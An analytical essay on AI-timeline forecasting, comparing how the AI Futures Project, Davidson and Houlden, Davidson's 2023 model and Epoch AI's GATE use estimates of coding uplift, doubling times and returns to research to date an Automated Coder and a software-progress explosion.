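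Lifland's caution seems right for February 2026. All the dates in the table fall well before 2049, which supports Kwa's narrower claim that the latest dates deserve less weight. But the table's dates range over five years, and nobody had measured any of the uplift values behind them.

Kokotajlo had already written in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons if someone had run a good study of it every six months. Kwa hoped to have hard evidence by the third quarter of 2026, but the evidence that arrived was weaker. METR's spring survey gave uplift values of 1.3x and 2x for two dates, but respondents estimated the earlier one from memory. In July, Kwa's simplest calculation from Anthropic's code output gave a serial uplift of about 2.83x, already above the January range even though that range was for parallel labor. In August, the AI Futures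 Project nevertheless gave coding uplift more weight than time horizons in its forecast, though it conceded that time horizons are easier to measure.

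## The August 2026 AI Futures update: extrapolating uplift itself

In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, today's coding uplift affected only the speed of research on the way to the Automated Coder. METR's time horizons determined how capable an Automated Coder had to be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set that requirement, one based on the current uplift and its growth rate and the other on AI companies' revenue. A forecaster who lowers today's uplift but not its growth rate now also moves the Automated Coder further away.

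The forecasters wanted an alternative because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one is enough. In December, Lifland required a horizon of about 125 years of skilled work. Kokotajlo required three years, then lowered this to one in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That change helped move Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, although nobody had learned anything new about what an Automated Coder needs. The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is also uncertain, but much less so than the time horizon it would need.

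### Three numbers and a date

The simplest version of the new method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, keeps doubling at a constant interval. It needs the current coding uplift (U_start), the uplift doubling time (D) and the coding uplift that an Automated Coder would provide (U_end):

time to Automated Coder = D × log2((U_end − 1) / (U_start − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a 2x speedup today, a doubling time of five months for the gain (the speedup minus 1), and a 20x speedup at the Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would therefore arrive in May 2028, 21 months after mid-August 2026.

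The 2x is a compromise between conflicting pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the low end of METR's late 2025 trial, as roughly a lower bound, because the trial was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. The high figure, 4x, comes from Anthropic's staff survey. Greenblatt also gave Kokotajlo a private estimate of 1.7x for research labor as a whole, and the uplift on coding alone is presumably higher.

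The table shows the number of months to an Automated Coder for other starting values and doubling times, with U_end kept at 20x:

| Coding uplift today | Doubling time 3.5 months | 5 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 1.5x | 18 | 26 | 42 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 21 |

With a five-month doubling time, the date ranges from September 2027 for a start at 4x to April 2030 for a start at 1.04x. Halving the gain over 1x adds one doubling time, so starting at 1.5x instead of 2x adds five months, and starting at 1.25x adds another five. Small differences between low uplifts can therefore change the date substantially. The two ends of METR's range, 1.04x and 1.2x, give dates almost 12 months apart, while 2x and 4x give dates only eight months apart. At 1x the formula gives no date, because doubling a gain of zero still gives zero.

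An error in the doubling time causes a proportional error in the forecast. Each extra month of doubling time adds more than four months to the forecast if the starting speedup is 2x, and almost nine if it is 1.04x.

A forecaster who changes their estimate of today's uplift usually has to change the growth rate too. Suppose uplift was 1.1x a year ago. If it is 2x today, the gain over 1x has grown tenfold in a year, so it doubles every 3.6 months and the Automated Coder is 15 months away. If it is 1.2x today, the gain has doubled once, and the Automated Coder is more than six years away. The table's five-month column gives 33 months for a 1.2x start, which is right only if uplift was below 1.1x a year ago.

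The forecast also depends on whether uplift means a speedup or an equivalent number of engineers. In August, Lifland and colleagues describe coding uplift as a speedup for software engineers. The December estimate was an equivalent number of engineers, and the AI Futures Model takes the square root of that number to get a speedup. Treating 2x as a number of engineers and converting only that input would lower the starting speedup to 1.41x and move the forecast about six months later.

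### Why 20 times

In the median case, the full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32x at the Automated Coder. The forecasters lowered this to 20x for the simple version because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The choice makes little difference, since Kokotajlo's 21 months become 25 with 32x and 33 even with 100x.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a more basic objection. A company would give up its human engineers only if AI could work without them, and no amount of speedup for engineers is evidence that it can. If AI greatly multiplies an engineer's output but can do nothing alone, a company with no engineers still produces nothing. One reply was that AI is taking over coding in a continuous transition, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it.

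The reply seems right if the tasks that still need people shrink steadily. It is weaker if AI remains unable to do a few of them, such as planning a component or deciding what the system should do. The reader later thought that 32x could be too high or too low. Managers might start giving requests directly to AI well before engineers reach 32x, or they might still need the best engineers long after those engineers have passed it.

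Halstead also raised the possibility that AI's honesty and judgment might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Weaknesses in these areas already reduce uplift, so the measured trend includes their effect. But the trend could slow before reaching 20x if they come to limit how much work people can safely hand over to AI.

### The doubling time and the staff surveys

The forecasters started from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months.

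The forecasters thought this was too fast, because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They wanted to know how uplift grows with capability, so they replaced the model's release date with the date when the old trend would have reached its score. This gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, so the same 3.6 doublings would have taken about a year at the old pace.

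Kokotajlo's five months is longer still, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both had a sense that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys suggest. So the input with the largest proportional effect on the date rests partly on two people's impressions. Other pairs of estimates give very different doubling times:

| Evidence | Uplift | Doubling time | Months to Automated Coder from 2x |
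|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's surveys, September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.25x to 4x | 2.0 months | 8 |
| The same surveys, corrected for Mythos Preview | 1.25x to 4x | 3.5 months | 15 |
| Anthropic's surveys, September 2025 to February 2026 | 1.25x to 2x | 2.5 months | 11 |
| Greenblatt's guesses, November 2025 to April 2026 | 1.3x to 1.55x | 5.7 months | 24 |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | 6.9 months | 29 |
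| METR's survey, expected change to March 2027 | 2x to 2.5x | 20.5 months | 87 |

Greenblatt's guesses and METR's survey cover more than coding, and METR's respondents mostly worked outside the leading companies. The February survey is useful because it doesn't involve Mythos Preview, so it needs no correction for an unusual model. It still gives a doubling time well below 3.5 months, but only 16 people answered it. Greenblatt's guesses involve Mythos Preview, and applying the forecasters' correction would lengthen their doubling time to about a year.

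The change in who answered also affects the estimated trend. In September 2025 Anthropic surveyed only heavy users of Claude Code (the top 30, according to the AI Futures Project), and a broader survey would probably have given less than 1.25x. Correcting for the change in sample therefore makes the trend faster. If the September answer had been 1.15x, the gain would have grown twentyfold, and the uncorrected doubling time would be 1.6 months instead of two. The doubling time is sensitive to the September answer because the early gain is small, and lowering the answer by 0.1 cuts that gain by 40%.

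Errors in people's perception could push the other way. The forecasters accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has grown a lot. That is true if staff always exaggerate the gain above 1x by the same proportion, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by the same proportion. For example, if every answer was 1.2 times too high, the true values were 1.04x and 3.33x, so the gain grew 56-fold, with a doubling time of 1.2 months. If every answer was 1.5 times too high, as in METR's 2025 trial, the true September value was below 1x and there is no doubling time to calculate.

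A growing bias is the more worrying case, because it would make the trend slower. If staff were right about 1.25x in September, but the true value in the spring was Kokotajlo's 2x rather than the reported 4x, the gain over 1x grew only fourfold. The doubling time would be 3.5 months before the correction for Mythos Preview and about 6.3 months after it, and Kokotajlo's forecast would move from 21 months to 27. Kokotajlo's inputs seem to imply a bias of this kind. A true uplift of 2x in August is hard to reconcile with a reported 4x in the spring unless staff were exaggerating the gain at least threefold by then. If they had also exaggerated it that much in September, the true uplift then was only 1.08x.

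Five months is still a reasonable guess. It is near the middle of the estimates, but the evidence would support anything from two to seven months, and perhaps more.

### How the full model uses the trend

The full model keeps its S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve depends on the current uplift, the spread of difficulty among coding tasks, and the level of capability at which AI can do all of them. When a forecaster uses time horizons, the time-horizon trend sets the level of capability. When a forecaster uses uplift, they instead enter the current doubling time, which fixes how steep the curve is today. The model then calculates where the curve reaches the Automated Coder.

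In the full model, uplift grows almost exponentially at first, as in the simple version, but its growth speeds up near the end as the last tasks that slow people down run out. The full model also allows growth in effective compute to change as AI speeds up research and as companies change how quickly they add staff and chips.

With Kokotajlo's settings, the uplift method gives a median of October 2027, according to the model's website as quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. That is seven months earlier than the simple version's May 2028. Part of the difference may come from running many simulations instead of setting every input to its median. The website's 10% and 90% dates for this method are November 2026 and May 2031.

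### Revenue as a third method

The forecasters also fit an exponential curve relating the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect a slowdown, and their median for current growth is between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At fivefold a year, revenue would take 17 months to grow tenfold, instead of 12.

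Forecasters can measure revenue far better than uplift. But they have to guess what revenue will be when the Automated Coder arrives, and revenue can change for reasons that have little to do with coding. For example, a company earns more if it moves chips from research to serving customers. Readers of the blog added that competition could keep revenue low even as AI improves, and that pilot projects and supplier-financed deals could raise it without any improvement in AI.

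Of the three methods, the forecasters gave the most weight to extrapolating uplift, because they think uplift's level at the Automated Coder is clearer and its growth is closer to exponential as effective compute increases. Kokotajlo gives this method about 50% of the weight, based on the figures on the website. The forecasters kept the other methods mainly because time horizons are easier to measure.

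### Whether three similar dates are three pieces of evidence

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, became somewhat more confident as a result.

The measurements are independent enough to serve as checks on one another. METR's tests, company accounts and staff surveys have different faults, so sampling problems at Anthropic would match errors in METR's task times only by coincidence. If extrapolating uplift had given a date of 2040 and extrapolating revenue had given 2027, the forecasters would have learned that at least one method was badly wrong.

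However, the methods share many inputs and assumptions. Each one needs a guess about a threshold that no company has reached, and the same three people made all the guesses. All three methods also use the same model, with the same forecasts of compute and staff and the same assumptions about diminishing returns. If chip supply grows more slowly than the forecasters expect, all three dates will be too early. The same improvement in coding agents, during late 2025 and 2026, also explains most of the recent growth in time horizons, reported uplift and revenue.

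The forecasters may also have steered the results without meaning to. They acknowledge this and say they tried not to look at the dates while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting the uplift inputs. Even someone who avoids calculating a date knows roughly what date a five-month doubling time implies. Close agreement between separate methods would normally be surprising with ranges this wide. With Kokotajlo's settings, the uplift method's 10% and 90% dates are four and a half years apart. The agreement is therefore decent evidence that the forecasters' beliefs are consistent, but weaker evidence that the date is right.

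Kokotajlo compared the result with a fourth method, which tracks progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This check also depends on the forecasters' judgment, since they wrote the scenario. It averages over many measures, and progress on uplift itself was much further behind the scenario than progress on the others.

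### The dates each forecaster gave

Each forecaster then adjusted the model's results for things it leaves out. The dates assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
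| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were both about half a year earlier than in April, when the AI Futures Project had put Lifland's at mid-2030. Kokotajlo barely adjusted the model's forecast. Lifland moved the model's date later to allow for unknown mistakes, as with the AI 2027 model, and for a possible training data bottleneck. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

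The forecasters also disagree about research taste, which matters more for what happens after the Automated Coder. Their median values for how fast AI's taste improves are 3 for Kokotajlo, 2.69 for Halstead and 2.3 for Lifland. A two-year gap between medians is large for people who work together and use the same model, which suggests that the method depends heavily on judgment even after the forecasters agree on the formula.

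### The November update

The August forecast was outdated in less than three months. In early November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI assistance was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

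All of the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 at somewhat under half.

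The three-parameter model gives an idea of how much of this change a higher starting value can explain. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5x in November. By Greenblatt's conversion, an overall speedup of 1.7x needs a serial labor speedup of about 3.8x across all research. If we enter 3.8x as the coding uplift and keep the five-month doubling time, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2028, only about four months earlier than before. A faster trend matters more. One version of the November analysis assumes that AI's overall speedup was 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, so the gain doubled about every 3.3 months. With that doubling time as well, the date moves to August 2027. (Coding uplift should be higher than 3.8x if AI helps less with other work, which would bring both dates forward a little.)

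METR's result also casts doubt on the correction for Mythos Preview. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time from 2 to 3.5 months because they expected Anthropic's index to return to its old pace. If the index has instead been growing almost twice as fast since October 2025, the same relation between uplift and capability gives a doubling time of a little under 2 months, close to the uncorrected figure.

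Extrapolating self-reported labor uplift at a constant rate gave the latest date of the simple methods in the November update, putting the Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. Methods based on research taste or the share of research that AI leads gave the second half of 2027. The full model, restricted to simulations with a 1.7x speedup in November, gave a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues think a constant doubling time may be too conservative, although self-reports may be too high. They had not worked out why developments were so unexpected under their August model.

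Any single estimate of the speedup is uncertain. METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, corresponds to a labor speedup of about 2x, less than Kokotajlo's August trend implied for coding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He also said that the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report could have helped competitors.

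Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real work than these extrapolations suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This is a stronger objection to the time-horizon method than to a good measurement of uplift, which would already reflect how AI performs on messy real tasks. But the forecasters had no such measurement and relied on surveys and guesses.

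## Models that start from a future milestone or a share of tasks

Extrapolating uplift requires an estimate of how much AI helps today. Some models avoid this by starting later, when AI can do all of AI research, and assuming a speedup for that moment. Others start with the share of tasks that AI can do and calculate a speedup from it.

### The speedup at full automation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published a model for Forethought in August 2025 that starts from a future milestone, when a company deploys AI that fully automates AI research. They define this as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that from then on the company's compute stays fixed and nobody slows the work down to understand it or make it safe. Better software gives the company more AI labor, which improves the software further.

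The initial speedup is how much faster software improves when this AI starts work than it did from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assume a range from 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a speedup between 2x and 4x is as likely as one between 16x and 32x.

They compared several ways of estimating it:

| Method | Speedup in software progress |
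|---|---|
| Asking AI researchers for the total gain from abundant labor | 10x |
| Asking about each source of gain separately | 28x |
| Asking how much less compute per person would slow research | 21x |
| AI 2027's estimate for a superhuman coder, a less capable AI | 5x |
| A Cobb-Douglas calculation | 15x |

The last row uses a labor exponent of 0.5. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many copies is a parallel gain, so Davidson and Houlden reduce the exponent to 0.3, which multiplies the pace by another 2.8. Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the labor exponent, and would be about 5x at 0.3 and 45x at 0.7, the ends of Greenblatt's range.

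Most of these estimates are above the median of 8x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value because weaker AI will already have sped up research before the milestone and found the easiest improvements. That reason is sensible, but the table doesn't show how much lower the value should be. The surveys also asked people to imagine a company unlike any they had worked in.

### Whether progress then speeds up or slows down

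After the initial speedup, the pace depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra copies of the AI help. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of copies makes progress 23% faster.

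Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies. With an 8x speedup, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After ten more doublings, the next would take three or four days if r stayed at 2.4, eight days if it stayed at 1.2, and about a month and a half if it stayed at 0.6.

Their median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to 4 to include better capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 1.7 because compute would no longer be growing, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before the milestone. Each adjustment is bigger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the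 threshold above which progress would accelerate, so the data alone can't show whether it would.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason for doubt. Most software progress might come from better data, and much of the measured gain might come from a handful of innovations that work best in large training runs. A company with fixed compute might find it hard to keep making gains of the second kind. (Epoch AI also thinks some analyses of a software explosion relied on estimates that were too conservative.)

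Software efficiency also has a limit, which Davidson and Houlden assume is between a million and ten thousand trillion times its level at the milestone, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In their model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. At the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, so progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

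This limit is the least certain input. Forethought's paper estimates how much more efficiently people learn than the AI would, then adds guesses about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. In the forum discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty was far larger than the simulations allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

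### Several years of progress in one

The simulations give a 56% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and a 17% chance of at least ten. A year of progress means the amount that compute and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of that progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. They round the results to 60% and 20% and warn against taking more than one digit seriously.

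The chance of three years' progress within four months is 41%, and the chance of ten years' progress in that time is 12%. The length of the whole explosion is inversely proportional to the initial speedup. If every value in the assumed range were a third as large, with a median of 2.7x instead of 8x, everything would take three times as long, and the 41% and 12% would become the chances for a full year. The headline probability, of three years' progress within one year, would therefore fall only from 56% to 41%, because many of the simulated explosions reach three years' progress in much less than a year.

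### A gradual increase from today's AI

The main version jumps from the recent pace of progress to the full speedup. Davidson and Houlden also tested a gradual version, in which AI initially makes software progress 10% faster and the speedup then rises linearly over five years to the value drawn for full automation.

They simply assume the 10% speedup. This matches the 1.1x in AI 2027 and in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, but the starting value has little effect here because the speedup's path is fixed in advance. If the speedup is set to rise to 8x, it reaches about 4.6x halfway through. Starting from 1.5x would raise that only to about 4.8x. In models where the gain over 1x keeps doubling, the same change would make every later milestone arrive much sooner.

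The straight line also makes the speedup from AI grow very fast at first. If the final value is 8x, software progress would be about 2.5 times as fast after one year, in August 2026. METR's October study of Anthropic implies a software speedup of about 1.5x to 2x, and most other estimates for 2026 are lower. The median path therefore looks too steep at the start, even though its starting value was reasonable.

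| AI progress | Sudden start | Gradual increase |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 24% |

The chance of ten years' progress in one year is nearly twice as high in the gradual version as in the main version, probably because of higher inputs rather than the gradual increase itself. Davidson and Houlden raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the limit from 11 years of progress to 14. In the main version, they had reduced both to allow for discoveries made before the milestone, but the gradual version simulates those discoveries. They also think the higher inputs explain the difference.

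### The 2023 model: from 20% to 100% of tasks

An older approach describes AI by the share of human work it can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them.

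The choice of 20% was fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI would already be transforming the economy. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, but thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was possible. He relied on indirect evidence, such as the difference in ability between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the relation between brain size and intelligence in people and animals.

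If AI can do a share f of research tasks, the smallest speedup is the 1/(1 − f) that Kwa later used for METR. Davidson's model adds that AI can do far more of its own tasks than people used to, which partly makes up for slower work elsewhere. With Davidson's assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, the most this can achieve is 1/(1 − f)^3:

| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speedup | Maximum speedup |
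|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01x | 1.03x |
| 6% | 1.06x | 1.20x |
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

These factors apply to research labor, and the full model also accounts for limited compute. It assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI might be doing 40% of research tasks when it can do 20% of all tasks.

Davidson put the share of tasks that AI could automate in 2023 below 1%. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labor, so automating 1% of that labor would be worth about $500 billion a year. Estimates of the size of the AI market were between $10 billion and $100 billion. Anyone can repeat this check with newer revenue figures, but revenue measures what customers pay for AI now. The model requires an estimate of what AI could do if organizations adapted to it, which could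 be much more. Revenue from the whole economy is also weak evidence about AI research, where companies adopt their own tools early.

AI's present share of tasks mainly affected timing. Once that share reached 6%, Davidson expected investors and governments to "wake up" and increase their spending on AI much faster. With Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% of tasks took five years, compared with about 12 if AI did not help. Across all the simulations, the median time for that step was 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

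The median date for full automation was 2043. That now looks late, partly because Davidson deliberately assumed slow software progress, with training efficiency doubling only every two and a half years. By 2025, Davidson and Houlden were assuming that it doubled every six months.

### GATE: a tenth of tasks already automated

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole world economy as AI gradually takes over labor tasks. It starts in 2025 with 10% of tasks automated by default, and users can set this share anywhere from 5% to 20%. The default is at least ten times Davidson's figure for two years earlier, mostly because Epoch AI counted something different.

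Epoch AI inferred the 10% from two kinds of historical data. Computing's share of world output had risen from nothing to about 0.1% by the 2000s. In GATE, tasks that computers do cheaply account for only a small part of total income, so a share of 0.1% implies that computers do about 10% of tasks. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo had also found that automation changed the task content of production by a net of about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Both figures cover decades of ordinary computing and machinery. Epoch AI calls the starting share a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly, and chose 10% partly so that computing would have some economic value at the start of the simulation.

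The share then stays at 10% until AI passes a threshold. By default, reaching it takes about 70,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025, though running models for longer can substitute for some of that compute. Above the threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. Changing the starting share therefore hardly affects when new automation begins.

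The 10% also does not correspond to a research speedup. GATE divides the labor of the whole economy into tasks, although *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it, like Davidson's model, as dividing up AI research. Research in GATE depends on how much money goes into it, and AI speeds it up by making the economy richer and further investment more attractive. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its current level. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, economic growth becomes very fast well before AI has automated most tasks.

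Better data on the present share would have to come from testing AI on individual tasks from real work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tried AI on tasks from their job, including rebuilding GATE's web interface, and counted a task as done only if the result was good enough to use. A representative set of such tests, weighted by how much each task mattered before AI, would measure the share directly. OpenAI's success rates for different research tasks are a step toward such a measurement.

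Uplift is a less reliable guide to the share of tasks AI does. OpenAI's headcount question implies a parallel labor speedup of about 1.7x. At that speedup, AI would be doing 41% of the researchers' tasks by the minimum formula but only 16% by the maximum formula.

### Judging a milestone speedup from today's uplift

People still do much of AI research, which limits today's uplift. Full automation removes that limit and leaves compute as the main constraint. An uplift of 1.5x now could therefore precede a speedup of either 3x or 30x at the milestone. A higher uplift today is better evidence that the milestone is close than that progress will be fast once AI reaches it.

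Present-day measurements could still help by showing how much software progress speeds up when staff work faster. Suppose a company found that its AI was equivalent to making its staff work four times as fast, and that its software was improving twice as fast as a result. That would imply a labor exponent of 0.5, the value Davidson and Houlden use to get 15x. If software was improving only 1.5 times as fast, the exponent would be about 0.29 and their calculation would give 5x. No company has published reliable figures for both speedups. Even with those figures, forecasters would have to extrapolate from a fourfold increase in working speed to 30 times the speed and 30 times the workforce, where limited compute could matter much more.

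Davidson and Houlden's 8x speedup is relative to the pace of software progress from 2020 to 2024. If AI has already doubled that pace by the time it can fully automate research, reaching 8x requires only a further fourfold increase.

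## How much the starting value changes a forecast

The starting speedup barely affects Davidson and Houlden's forecast, but a small change in it can move the August 2026 forecast by almost a year. This is because the two models use the number for different purposes.

### Doubling the gain in each model

The models measure uplift in different units, so a fair comparison is to double the gain over 1x in each and leave everything else alone:

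| Model | What the starting value sets | Change | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, gradual version | The first point on a path fixed in advance | 1.1x to 1.2x | About 1% more software progress over five years |
| AI 2027, intended formula | The pace at the start of a fixed distance | 1.1x to 1.2x | About 3 months earlier |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | The shape of the automation curve | 1.4x to 1.8x | 2 to 3 months earlier |
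| AI Futures Project, August 2026 formula | The distance still to go | 1.5x to 2x | 5 months earlier |
| Kwa's model for METR | The distance still to go | 1.3x to 1.6x | About 9 months earlier |

(These are simplified calculations. The AI 2027 row puts the superhuman coder 60 months away at the 2024 pace. The December row puts the Automated Coder five years away at the pace people would manage alone, and uses the square root and Greenblatt's conversion to turn coding uplift into faster progress.)

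In AI 2027, the starting value multiplies the pace of progress. Raising it from 1.1x to 1.2x makes AI improve about 5% faster at first. Most of the acceleration comes later, and the speedup reaches the same 8.5x from either starting value. With the interpolation error, the change would have shifted the forecast by only about one month.

In Kwa's model and the August formula, the starting value shows how far AI has already come. Doubling the starting gain leaves one fewer doubling to wait for, which shortens the forecast by about nine months in the middle of Kwa's ranges. But in Kwa's tests, the speed of automation affected the forecast more than the starting value did.

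In the December model, time horizons fixed the position of the Automated Coder, and the starting value only calibrated the curve leading to it. The August update left the model largely the same but began to use uplift to fix that position too. As a result, the starting value went from having little influence on the date to being one of the main things that determine it.

### What a true 4x would mean

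Greenblatt's April essay for Redwood Research uses the starting speedup as a sign of how far along AI progress is. Greenblatt's best guess for the serial labor speedup at Anthropic was 1.55x, and the median forecast for the Automated Coder was four years away. If the speedup were 4x, that median would fall to about 1.3 years, and the median for a later milestone, "AI R&D parity", would fall from five years to 2.5.

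Attributing this to faster research would be misleading, because forecasters could already see roughly how fast AI was improving in April. Learning that AI deserved more of the credit for that progress would not have made the models improve any faster. The misleading calculation uses Greenblatt's conversion, in which a 4x labor speedup makes overall progress 1.76 times as fast, compared with 1.18 times for 1.55x. A fixed amount of progress that takes four years at the lower speed would then take 2.7 years at the higher one.

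Greenblatt attributes almost all of the change to AI being closer to the milestones than previously thought, rather than to faster progress from the same position. The dates fit this explanation, since the gap between the two medians is one year in the original forecast and 1.2 years in the conditional one. If Greenblatt had mainly expected faster progress, the gap should have shrunk.

The three-parameter formula can also produce both Automated Coder dates with the same growth rate. If the gain doubles about every 13 months, and an Automated Coder provides a serial labor speedup of about 8x, a starting speedup of 1.55x puts the milestone four years away and a starting speedup of 4x puts it 1.3 years away. Two dates are enough to fix two unknowns, so this match doesn't test the formula. A 13-month doubling time is also much longer than the 5.7 months implied by Greenblatt's own guesses for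 November 2025 and April 2026, so Greenblatt was probably not reasoning from a constant doubling time.

Greenblatt considers current uplift an unusually practical disagreement among forecasters, because better measurements could settle it. Greenblatt guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect the milestones later if measurements showed that uplift was much lower than they think.

### A higher starting value means slower people

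Kwa's model for METR assumes that companies, with AI's help, were increasing software efficiency fivefold a year in January 2026. If the software progress speedup was 1.1x, a year of work without AI would have produced 1/1.1 as many doublings, so efficiency would have grown 5^(1/1.1), or about 4.3-fold. It would have grown about 3.45-fold if the speedup was 1.3x, and 2.2-fold if it was 2x.

The AI Futures Project's December model counted AI's help twice. It treated the current pace of research, which already includes that help, as the unaided pace, because this was easier to simulate. Kwa's model avoids double counting by setting the total speedup at the start to fivefold, whatever share of the work AI is doing.

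Suppose METR's time horizon doubles three times a year. People alone would raise effective compute tenfold a year, but AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast, so effective compute actually grows almost 16-fold. A model with the December assumption matches the three doublings to the tenfold growth, so each doubling requires a 2.15-fold increase in effective compute. At the actual 16-fold pace, the model then forecasts 3.6 doublings a year, so it starts out 20% faster than the trend it was supposed to fit. An Automated Coder 12 doublings away would arrive in 3.3 years instead of four, even if the speedup from AI stayed at 1.2.

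In the August version, which corrects this, the AI Futures Project also ties its display to measured progress by setting today's Epoch Capabilities Index at 161 and its current growth at 15 points a year. Entering a higher uplift changes how much of that growth the model attributes to AI, but current growth stays at 15 points a year.

The correction makes the starting value matter even less as a direct multiplier. With today's measured pace held fixed in the simplified AI 2027 case, raising the starting speedup from 1.1x to 1.2x brings the milestone less than two months closer, instead of three. In the December model, the effect falls to less than a month.

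A higher starting value can also affect what a forecaster should believe about diminishing returns. Suppose a company's index rises 15 points a year both before and after AI begins to speed up overall progress by 1.2x. Without AI, the company would now gain only 12.5 points a year, even though it has more staff and compute than before. One explanation is that the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown faster than the forecaster assumed. That would also slow future progress, offsetting part of the gain from the higher starting value. The inference is weaker for Anthropic, where METR found that progress had nearly doubled in speed. Either way, it is a mistake to raise the starting value without changing any other parameter.

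### When acceleration sustains itself

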